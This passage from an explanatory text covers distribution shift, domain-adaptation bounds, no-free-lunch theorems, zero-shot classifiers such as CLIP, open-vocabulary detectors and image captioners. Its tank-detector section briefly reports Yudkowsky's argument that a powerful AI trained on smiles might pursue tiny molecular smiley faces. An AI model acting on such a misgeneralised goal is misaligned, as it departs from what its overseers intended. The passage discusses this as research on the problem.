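ImageNetV2 has ten photographs of every class where the validation set has fifty, so no class became more common relative to the others. The photographs within each class changed. To separate changes like these, researchers write the distribution as a product in one of two ways:

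P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y | x) stays the same. The 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime pictures and used at night. A cat photographed at night should still be labeled a cat, so a predictor that had learned the right rule for every possible image would lose no accuracy. Real predictors lose accuracy because training tested their rule only on daytime pictures.

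Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while pictures with a given label still look the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports large differences in these frequencies. In the test data from Duke University, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 in the data from Emory University and 447 of 449 in the data from iCAD.

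Imagine a type of mammogram that turns out to be malignant 70% of the time at Duke. A classifier trained there with log loss should give it a probability of 0.7. At Duke the odds of malignancy for any mass are 36 to 42, or 0.86, and at Emory they are 27 to 76, or 0.36. If nothing else differs, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for this mammogram by 0.36/0.86, which takes them from 2.33 to 0.97. Its chance of being malignant at Emory is therefore 49%, and the more likely answer has changed to "benign" although the picture is the same. (The real sites also differed in other ways, including the ages of their patients.)

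Label shift usually changes the mix of pictures too, because when tumours become more common, so do pictures of them. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between label shift and covariate shift subtle. The look of each class stays fixed under label shift, whereas covariate shift leaves the right label for each picture unchanged.

In concept shift, the mix of pictures stays the same but P(y | x) changes, so the same picture gets a different label. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain hazy patches in a chest X-ray "bacterial pneumonia". *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that the label for the same patches might now be "COVID-19 pneumonia". Labels can also differ between hospitals at the same time, for example if one hospital uses a different grading scale or relies on trainees.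 *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift and warns that relabelling some of the pictures may be the only remedy.

Label shift is a change in the output distribution, and concept shift is often a change in the labelling convention, but neither changes the output type. Some writers also use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, which is the separate problem of unknown objects. Collecting new pictures without labels can reveal covariate shift but not pure concept shift, because in pure concept shift the distribution of pictures stays the same.

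### A bound for a different distribution

Hoeffding's inequality relates a predictor's test score to its accuracy on the distribution that produced the test set. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that the inequality does not hold across distributions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a bound that holds across distributions for predictors with two possible outputs, such as "cat" and "not cat".

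Call the training distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. (S now stands for a distribution and not for a test set.) Let H be the set of all predictors that the training method could produce. Then for every predictor h in H,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

If the source is daytime pictures and the target is night-time pictures, the first term is the error on daytime pictures, which an ordinary test set measures.

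The second term, half the divergence, compares how often two predictors in H disagree on the day pictures with how often they disagree on the night pictures. It is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs in H. Estimating it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence.

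The third term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of daytime and night-time error that any single predictor in H can achieve. If λ is large, no predictor in H does well on both, so we can't expect training on daytime pictures alone to find one that works at night.

To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor with the lowest joint error. At night, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the night-time error of h* plus their night-time disagreement rate. That rate exceeds their daytime disagreement rate by at most half the divergence. By day, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their daytime disagreement rate is at most the sum of their daytime errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

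If the daytime error is 5%, half the divergence is 10%, and the joint error is 4%, the night-time error is at most 19%. This is only an upper limit, so the actual error could be 5% or lower. For large networks, the bound is often useless. If H is flexible enough to contain two predictors that agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every night-time one, half the divergence is 100%, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

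The X-ray example shows why the third term is necessary. Suppose that 10% of X-rays show hazy patches of the relevant kind, and that the correct output for these X-rays changes from "bacterial pneumonia" to "anything else", the only other output. The pictures are the same, so the divergence is zero. But any predictor is wrong about each of these X-rays either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%. A predictor that was perfect before is now wrong 10% of the time. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that reducing the divergence to zero may not be enough.

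The bound also assumes that source and target share one output space. Every error in it is a disagreement between two answers from the same pair, so it can't account for a third answer that exists only in the target. If we count every picture that needs the third answer as a mistake, then every predictor in H makes that mistake, so λ is at least as large as the share of such pictures, and more daytime training can't reduce it.

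### No free lunch and inductive bias

A predictor need not fail on pictures unlike its training data, though a group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems seems to imply that it must. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal that have three features each, and the example works equally well with tiny images.

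There are eight possible images of three pixels if each pixel is black or white. Suppose a training set labels six of them "cat" or "not cat". The other two can be labelled in four ways, all consistent with the training set. Whatever a predictor answers for those two images, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, its expected accuracy on the two images is 50%, the same as guessing. David Wolpert generalized this in the 1990s, proving that all learning methods do equally well on new inputs when averaged equally over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

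Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal average because it amounts to assuming that the labels of new images are unrelated to the labels of old ones, which would make learning impossible. They see no reason to accept this assumption, and without it the claim that all methods are equivalent no longer follows. This leaves a weaker claim, that for any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among the rules that fit the training data equally well, and its success depends on whether that preference suits the situation.

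*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible labelling rule. In effect, the inner product is high when the method gives more weight to the rules that actually occur.

There is good evidence that the preferences of neural networks suit many real problems. Random data can hardly ever be compressed, and at most one random string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10 into far less space than random labels would take up. The rules that connect the pictures with their labels are therefore much simpler than a typical rule in Wolpert's average.

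Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks are biased towards simple rules, even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on flight delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them. GPT-3 and untrained language models both gave higher probability to simple number sequences. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a general bias towards simplicity could succeed on all structured problems.

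Only some of these failures are therefore unavoidable. A predictor can't output a label outside its output space, and when two conventions require different answers for the same picture, no single answer can satisfy both. No method that uses only data can do well in every situation. But accuracy at night or in another hospital is possible, though not guaranteed. A predictor with a suitable bias may do as well there as it did in testing, and training on pictures from across the web leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. Even on ImageNetV2, the best classifiers chose the official label for 72% of the photographs, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

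### The tank detector

This gap between success in testing and success in use came up early in the debate about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that the training examples would not determine what counts as a smile in situations nobody had photographed, so a powerful machine might count tiny molecular smiley faces.

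He illustrated the point with a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

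The story is probably not true. Yudkowsky himself wrote that it "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of it back to 1992 and finds that they contradict one another and lead to no original source. In some versions the clue is the weather, and in others it is the time of day or how the film was developed. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether a network might have learned such a clue.

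The tank story's reasoning is more reliable than its history. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 correct answers out of 100 mean a true accuracy of at least 86%, with 95% confidence, but only on photographs taken in the same way. On those photographs, the rules "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" give the same answers, so the training data provided no basis for choosing between them, and a preference for simple rules might well lead to the weather rule. If half of the Pentagon's photographs showed tanks, whatever the weather, the two rules would disagree on half of them. Half the divergence, which is a term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, would then be at least 0.5, so the bound would allow the 50% error that the Pentagon found.

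Yudkowsky went further and wrote that even the slightest difference in context removes the statistical guarantee. That is true of Hoeffding's inequality, but the later bound weakens only slightly when the divergence and the joint error are both small. It is hard to know whether they are, because estimating the joint error requires labelled pictures from the new setting, and anyone who has those can test the predictor on them directly.

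## Replacing the label list with vectors for class names

A classifier with 1,000 outputs can't name a 1,001st class. In 2013, two systems from Google, DeViSE and ConSE, got around this by producing a vector instead of a label. They place the image's vector in the same space as vectors for class names and answer with the closest name, which can belong to a class for which the system had no labelled images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made this approach as accurate as a standard ImageNet classifier. However, someone still has to write the list of names that the system compares with the image.

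### DeViSE

Vectors for class names can come from text alone. For *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues trained a small network on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia to predict which terms appear near each other. The network learned a vector for each of about 155,000 terms, and terms that occur in similar contexts got similar vectors. The closest terms to "tiger shark" included "bull shark", "blacktip shark" and "great white shark".

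The team then took AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet-1k, and replaced its output layer with one that turns the network's 4,096 features into 500 numbers, the length of a word vector. To compare an image's vector with a label's, DeViSE uses the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. During training, each wrong label contributes

max(0, 0.1 − correct + wrong)

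to the loss, where "correct" and "wrong" are the image's dot products with the two labels. Suppose a photograph of a tiger shark scores 0.60 with "tiger shark", 0.55 with "hammerhead" and 0.10 with "teapot". "Hammerhead" adds 0.05 to the loss because it comes within 0.1 of the correct label, and "teapot" adds nothing. Frome and colleagues also tried simply pulling each image's vector towards the vector of its label. That gave about half the accuracy, which they put down to its ignoring wrong labels that are even closer to the image.

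Suppose DeViSE is given a photograph of an oceanic whitetip shark, a species it has no labelled pictures of. The photograph's features resemble those of the sharks in the training set, so its vector should land near the vectors for those sharks' names. The vector for "oceanic whitetip shark" is also nearby, because the name appears in similar contexts on Wikipedia. If the alternative is "nuclear submarine", DeViSE has a good chance of choosing correctly.

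### ConSE

ConSE, introduced in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013), produces the same kind of vector without further training. It keeps AlexNet's softmax output and averages the word vectors of the ten most probable classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the paper's example, the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "lion" and 0.4 for "tiger". The average falls between the two word vectors, probably close to the vector for "liger", a cross between the two animals.

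To see this in numbers, imagine word vectors with only two entries: lion at (1, 0), tiger at (0.6, 0.8) and liger halfway between them at (0.8, 0.4). The weighted average is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 0.32).

ConSE compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average has a cosine of 0.93 with lion, 0.85 with tiger and 0.995 with liger, so the answer is "liger". If the classifier had given "lion" a probability of 95%, the average would have been (0.98, 0.04) and the answer would have been "lion", with a cosine of 0.999 against 0.91 for "liger".

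### Accuracy on unseen classes

Both teams tested their systems on ImageNet photographs from classes outside the 1,000 used in training. The easiest test set has 1,589 labels, all within two steps of a training class in ImageNet's hierarchy. The next includes labels up to three steps away, and the hardest includes every class in the full ImageNet collection that was not used in training. The table gives top-1 accuracy, first with only the unseen labels to choose from and then with the 1,000 training labels added.

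| Unseen labels | DeViSE | ConSE | DeViSE, training labels added | ConSE, training labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,589 | 6.0% | 9.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 7,860 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20,841 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier would score zero in every row. ConSE's scores of 9.4% and 1.4% are about 150 and 290 times the rates expected from guessing on their respective tests. Norouzi and colleagues think ConSE does better than DeViSE because DeViSE's learned mapping fits the training labels too closely.

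Adding the training labels to the list makes both systems much less accurate. They usually choose a training label, which is always wrong because none of the test photographs shows a training class. The lion example suggests why they do this: when the classifier is confident, the average is almost exactly the vector of a training label. The correct label is often close behind. With the longer list, ConSE's first guess was right for 0.3% of photographs in the easiest set, but one of its first two was right for 6.2%. Vectors let the systems output names of classes they weren't trained on, but training on 1,000 classes still made those names unlikely.

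Another weakness of word vectors is that things with related meanings may not look alike. Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, compared visual similarity, measured from a classifier's outputs, with similarity of meaning, measured from WordNet. The classes that looked most like "red wine" included "goblet" and "measuring cup", while those closest in meaning included "eggnog" and "meat loaf". Vectors learned from Wikipedia can have the same problem because their training uses no pictures.

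### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP learns its text vectors from images and text together. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. They first trained a network to predict the text word by word, as a captioning system does, but it learned slowly. A simpler network that predicted the words in no particular order learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times faster. Training that network only to match each image with its text made learning another four times faster.

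CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table with a row for each image and a column for each text. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N cells are mismatches. CLIP then multiplies every cosine by a learned scale factor. The result is the score sᵢⱼ for image i and text j.

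The loss treats each row as a classification problem in which the N texts are the classes and the image's own text is the correct label. It treats each column the same way, with the images as the classes. For pair k, the loss is the average of the two log losses:

−½ ln(exp(sₖₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sₖⱼ)) − ½ ln(exp(sₖₖ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢₖ)).

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the first image scores 2 with its own text and 1 and 0 with the others. These are the same scores as the kitchen photograph's, so softmax again gives the correct text a probability of 0.67, and the log loss is 0.41. If the first text scores 2 with its own image and 0 with the others, the probability is 0.79 and the log loss is 0.24. The loss for the pair is the average of the two, 0.32. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of matching pairs and lower the rest.

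Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion cells. Every batch is in effect a new classification task, with 32,768 classes and one example of each. An ImageNet classifier can learn a fixed set of weights for "laptop", because "laptop" is always the same output. CLIP's classes change at every step, so it has to learn to compute the weights for a class from its text. After training, it can do this for any text, so a user can change the list of classes without retraining.

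Like ImageNet's single labels, the loss can count an accurate description as wrong. If two photographs in a batch both show dogs on beaches, the loss treats the second photograph's caption as wrong for the first, even if that caption describes both equally well.

### A three-class example

To classify a photograph, a user gives CLIP a list of class names. The text encoder turns each name into a vector. CLIP then computes the cosine between each name's vector and the image's vector, multiplies it by the scale factor and applies softmax. The example below uses invented cosines and a scale factor of 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed. The photograph is the one of a giraffe that an earlier three-class classifier labeled a notebook computer.

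| Class name | Cosine | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | 0.29 | 29 | 0.992 |
| zebra | 0.24 | 24 | 0.007 |
| horse | 0.22 | 22 | 0.001 |

The cosines are close together, but after scaling, a lead of 0.05 makes "giraffe" e⁵ or about 148 times as probable as "zebra".

Now the user replaces "giraffe" with "desk", which has a cosine of 0.17. The probabilities become 0.88 for "zebra", 0.12 for "horse" and 0.001 for "desk". The photograph and its vector have not changed, but CLIP now labels the giraffe a zebra with fairly high confidence, because softmax still only compares the listed classes with one another.

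A second list of outside names, like those Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, would help here only if it included "giraffe" or a very similar name. With "giraffe" on that list, the exponentials of "zebra", "horse" and "desk" make up 0.8% of the total for both lists, so the system can reject the photograph.

### Matching ResNet-50

With ImageNet's 1,000 class names as its list, CLIP reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's labelled images. This matched the original ResNet-50, which had trained on those images. An earlier system that also learned from web text had reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image features, and these needed 16 labelled ImageNet pictures per class to match the accuracy CLIP achieved from the names alone.

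This is zero-shot classification in the sense that CLIP had no labelled training set for the classes, but it had almost certainly seen pictures of them. Radford and colleagues built their dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included the entries of WordNet, the source of ImageNet's class names. DeViSE and ConSE had no pictures of their unseen classes, so CLIP's 76.2% and ConSE's 1.4% measure different things. CLIP shows that ordinary captions can replace an annotator's labels, but it is weaker evidence that a system can recognise something it has never seen.

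Copies of the test photographs in CLIP's training data don't seem to explain the result. Radford and colleagues compared 35 test collections with the training data and found an average overlap of 3.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. However, they acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's accuracy on full validation sets while developing it, so some adaptive overfitting is possible.

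CLIP did worse on tasks that web captions seldom cover. Its accuracy at judging the distance to the nearest car was close to chance, and it read handwritten digits less accurately than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. It was also weak at counting objects and telling aircraft models apart.

Web captions also follow a labelling convention, which CLIP learned. The text with a web image is rarely a single word, so CLIP classifies images more accurately with "A photo of a laptop" than with "laptop". Wording every class name this way raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues gained another 3.5 points by writing each name in 80 ways, such as "a photo of a big laptop" and "a photo of a small laptop", and averaging the vectors. A sentence can also show which meaning of a word the user intends. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine,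 and "boxer" in a collection of pet photographs means a dog, although CLIP might take it to mean an athlete.

### Why the label list matters

CLIP's answers depend heavily on which names the user supplies. Radford and colleagues showed this with 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset labeled by age, gender and race. Their list had 14 labels combining a race with a gender, four non-human labels (such as "animal" and "gorilla") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave one of the non-human or crime-related labels to 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9. The team then added the label "child" and repeated the test.

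| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The photographs and the network were the same in both runs. Most of the offensive answers for young children came up because the list had no suitable label for a child, but adding one made little difference for adults. The list also can't be the reason CLIP gave non-human labels to about 14% of the photographs of Black people and to fewer than 8% of those of any other group, because all the groups had the same list. That difference must come from what CLIP learned in training or from differences between the photographs.

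A longer list can also hurt accuracy. Radford and colleagues wrote captions for 515 images from surveillance cameras and asked CLIP to choose the right caption from at least six. It was right 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car in place of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the misleading caption for 40.7% of the images. The first test showed that CLIP could tell a car park from a school campus, but it didn't measure how often CLIP would get the details wrong.

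### Finding and outlining objects by name

A user can also search for objects within a picture by name. An object detector proposes regions that might contain objects, computes features for each region, and gives it a class and a box. An ordinary detector learns a set of weights for each class, as an ImageNet classifier does. *Multi-Modal Classifiers for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (Kaul, Xie and Zisserman, 2023) describes how many newer detectors replace those weights with vectors from a text encoder like CLIP's. In this approach, called open-vocabulary detection, the vectors stay fixed while the rest of the detector trains, and the user can provide new ones later.

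A name alone may not be enough for the detector, since "nail" could mean part of a finger or a piece of metal. Kaul and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-3 write ten descriptions of what each class looks like, and averaged the descriptions' vectors. On LVIS, a collection of photographs that includes many rare classes, this worked better than earlier methods that used only the name. A user who doesn't know what an object is called can supply example pictures of it instead.

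Segmentation systems mark the exact pixels that belong to an object. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines everything in the picture that matches. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues trained it on images labelled with 4 million different phrases (*SAM 3*, 2025).

Unlike CLIP, SAM 3 can indicate that an object is absent. One part of the network estimates the probability that the picture contains anything matching the phrase. Another part estimates the probability that each region matches, assuming something in the picture does, and SAM 3 multiplies the two. If the probability that the picture contains a giraffe is 0.02, a region that would otherwise match with a probability of 0.9 scores only 0.018. SAM 3 evaluates each phrase separately, so the probabilities for different phrases don't have to sum to one.

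SAM 3 learned to recognize when an object was absent by training on phrases that were plausible but wrong for the picture. Carion and colleagues measured how well it judged whether an object was present, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With 30 such phrases per image in training, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.68. Absent phrases are easy to supply because most things a phrase could name are missing from almost any picture, whereas an ImageNet classifier's "none of these" output goes unused for lack of training examples.

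On Meta's own test, which combines that judgement with the accuracy of the outlines, SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. It did poorly on RF100-VL, a group of datasets with many specialised labels. Its average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls with false alarms, was only 15.2. Training on ten examples per class raised this to 36.5, so new labelled pictures still helped a great deal when the class names were specialised.

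Other recent detectors also do well without training on the classes they are tested on. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) reports an AP of 47.7 on part of LVIS, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports 40.6 for a real-time detector.

These scores are usually measured with one fixed name for each class, and a different name can change them considerably. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors on 30 classes, using several equivalent names for each, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". It used only pictures that contained the class. The table shows AP on COCO photographs, with a box counted as correct if it overlaps the true one reasonably well.

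| Detector | Average over wordings | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 47.9 | 67.7 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 78.9 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World-v2 have nearly the same average, but the gap between the best and worst wordings is 23.4 points for Grounding DINO and 6.6 for YOLO-World-v2. On LVIS, Grounding DINO's gap was 29.9 points. In one photograph, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for both "person" and "human", but its confidence was 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". A threshold of 0.10 would keep the box for "person" and discard it for "human".

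Thakur and Singhal needed the correct answers to find the best and worst wordings, so a typical user would see smaller differences. A detector can also be fairly stable, as OWLv2 was with a gap of about 5 points on both collections. But newer systems can still be sensitive to wording. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) reports that even small edits to some class names noticeably reduced the accuracy of a system built on SAM 3.

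A person who doesn't know what a picture contains can't write a good list of names for any of these systems. Carion and colleagues partly avoided this problem by connecting SAM 3 to a language model that looks at the picture, proposes noun phrases and checks the outlines SAM 3 returns. *VL-SAM-v3* calls the task open-ended detection when the system has to generate the names itself.

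## Captions as sequences of predicted words

A captioning system writes its own description of an image, whereas CLIP needs a list of names from its user. The system writes one word at a time, picking each from a fixed dictionary much as an ImageNet classifier picks a label, and it could write more sentences than anyone could list. The captioners of the mid-2010s produced little of this variety, and on COCO several of them repeated a training caption word for word more than half the time.

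### How Show and Tell writes a caption

In *Show and Tell* (2014), Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues built a captioner from two networks. The first, the image encoder, is an ImageNet classifier without its output layer. It turns a photograph into features, which the system converts into a vector of 512 numbers. The second is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. In an LSTM, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new item to add, and how much of the result to output.

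The captioner takes the image vector as its first input, as if it were a word, followed by a special start word. Its output layer then uses softmax to give every word in the dictionary a probability. The captioner picks a word, takes that word's vector as its next input, and scores the whole dictionary again. The caption ends when the captioner picks a special stop word, so it also learns from its training data how long a caption should be.

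The dictionary consists of the words that occur at least five times in the training captions. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes a captioner of the same design with a dictionary of 8,857 words. Choosing each word is therefore a classification with about nine times as many classes as ImageNet-1k. The captioner can never write a word outside its dictionary, even if a picture clearly shows the thing the word names.

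The image encoder also has some limits that come from its training on ImageNet. At first the team left the encoder unchanged while they trained the rest of the system on captions. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) describe an extended version in *Show and Tell*, for which they trained the encoder on captions too. The captions then began to get colours right, as in "a blue and yellow train". They suggest that the encoder had been discarding colour because ImageNet's classes didn't require it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that their network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks learned little that would separate a dog from a cat.

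### The probability of a sentence

To find the probability of a whole caption, the system multiplies the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the image and all the words before it. If I is the image and S₁ to Sₙ are the words, with the stop word last, the chain rule of probability gives

p(S₁, …, Sₙ | I) = p(S₁ | I) × p(S₂ | I, S₁) × … × p(Sₙ | I, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

Given a photograph of a giraffe, a captioner that writes only two-word captions might assign a probability of 0.6 to "tall" as the first word and 0.4 to "giraffe". If the first word is "tall", the second is equally likely to be "giraffe" or "animal". If the first word is "giraffe", the second is "standing" with probability 0.9 or "eating" with probability 0.1. The stop word then follows with probability 1, so the probability of "giraffe standing" is 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36.

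The training loss for a caption is the sum of the log losses for its words. If an annotator wrote "giraffe standing", the loss is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.9 − ln 1 = −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

As with an ImageNet label, log loss is lowest when each word's probability matches how often annotators used it at that point in the caption. The best probability for a whole caption is the product of these frequencies, which equals the share of annotators who would write exactly that caption for such a picture. A captioner that reached this optimum and sampled its words from these probabilities would repeat training captions about as often as people do.

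### Beam search

Show and Tell searches for the most probable caption, but there are far too many captions to check them all. Taking the most probable word at each step can miss the most probable caption. For the giraffe, that method starts with "tall" and produces a caption with probability 0.30, while "giraffe standing" has probability 0.36.

Beam search keeps several partial captions instead of one. At each step it extends each one by every word in the dictionary, then keeps the k most probable results. With k = 2, it keeps both "tall" and "giraffe" after the first step and finds "giraffe standing" at the second.

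Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20, which scored 2 points higher than a beam of 1 on BLEU. BLEU measures, on a scale up to 100, how much of a caption's wording also occurs in the captions people wrote for the same picture. When they later tried other sizes, a beam of 3 did best, even though a wider beam generally finds more probable captions. They concluded that either the captioner had overfitted or a caption's probability was a poor guide to how people would rate it.

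### How many of the captions were new

COCO's training captions include almost none of the roughly 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings. Most of those strings are nonsense, but the sensible ones vastly outnumber the training captions. Even so, Show and Tell's top caption was already in the training set 80% of the time with a beam size of 20, and 60% of the time with a beam size of 3.

About half of the captioner's 15 most probable captions for each image were new, and these scored about as well as the others on BLEU. They seldom came first, probably because the most probable caption tends to be a generic one. Suppose 100 annotators describe very similar pictures of meals. Three write "a close up of a plate of food", and the other 97 each write a unique caption. The generic caption has a probability of 0.03 and every other caption has 0.01, so a search for the most probable caption always returns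 the generic one.

Experiments in *Speaking the Same Language* (Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2017) support this explanation. With beam search, 34% of a standard captioner's sentences were new. When the researchers drew five captions at random and kept the most probable, 52% were new. Of the captions people wrote for the same photographs, 93% were new.

They then trained the captioner to fool a second network, which learned to tell sets of human captions from sets of generated ones. Each set had five captions for one picture, so the second network could detect a captioner that kept repeating itself. With beam search, the share of new sentences rose from 34% to 69%, and the number of different words in the captions from 756 to 1,508, compared with 3,347 for people. METEOR, another score based on overlap with human captions, fell from 0.272 to 0.239. But human judges preferred the new captioner's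 description for 36.9% of images and the old one's for 34.8%, so the captions had become more varied without getting worse. The output type was the same throughout, so it can't have been what made the standard captioner repeat itself.

The amount of repetition also depends on the dataset. *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2017) compared four ways of combining the image with the words, including the one used in Show and Tell.

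| Training and test data | Captioners: captions already in training set | People: captions already in training set | Captioners: share of known words used | People: share of known words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 9–13% | 1% | 11–14% | 47% |
| Flickr30k | 7–11% | 0% | 4–6% | 29% |
| COCO | 41–63% | 7% | 5–8% | 35% |

Flickr8k and Flickr30k are smaller collections of captioned photographs. Some of the difference arises because a larger training set has more captions to match by chance, and captions written by people also match most often on COCO. Tanti and colleagues suspect that the datasets are highly stereotyped. They concluded that a word has to appear very often in the training captions before a captioner will use it, so the cut-off of five occurrences excludes few words that the captioner would have used.

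### Copying captions on purpose

If captioners trained on COCO often repeat its captions, a system that only copies captions should do nearly as well. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) built one in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*. Their system looks for a training caption that would suit many photographs similar to the new picture. Copying a caption from the single most similar photograph works badly because one annotator's sentence may mention details that the new picture lacks.

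The system first computes features for the new photograph and finds the 80 training photographs with the most similar features, measured by cosine similarity. Each has five captions, which gives 400 candidates. The system picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the 200 other candidates closest to it. Leaving out the rest stops unusual captions from affecting the choice.

If all 80 photographs show red cars, the chosen caption can safely mention a red car. If the cars' colours vary, a caption that just says "a car" will match more of the other captions. The copier's captions are therefore more specific when the training set contains many close matches.

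The copier compares captions using CIDEr, a score that measures overlap in wording and gives rarer phrases more weight. Researchers also use CIDEr to compare a system's captions with people's. Scores can exceed 1, and some papers multiply them by 100. On COCO's official test set, the copier scored 0.886, below the best of seven caption generators (0.912) but above the other six, including Show and Tell (0.834).

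In the 2015 COCO captioning contest, the final version of Show and Tell had a CIDEr score of 0.943, while captions written by people scored 0.854. CIDEr gives higher scores to the wording that most annotators would use, and individual people often choose something else. Judges rated only 27.3% of Show and Tell's captions as at least as good as a person's, compared with 63.8% of the captions written by people.

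The copier depended on good features. On part of the validation set, it scored 0.23 with simple measurements of contours and textures and 0.72 with features from an ImageNet classifier. Training the classifier further to predict common caption words raised the score to 0.90.

Later work suggests that COCO's training captions cover its test photographs even better than these scores imply. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) retrieved 40 captions for each test image and used people's captions of that image to pick the best one, which gave a CIDEr of 1.304. No real system could choose that well, but the score means that the 40 usually included a close match for people's captions. Some captioners now take retrieved captions as input. *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (2024) reports that 49% of the tokens in one such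 system's output also appeared in the retrieved text when it was given one caption, and 76% when it was given four. Common words such as "a" must account for some of this overlap.

### Photographs unlike the training set

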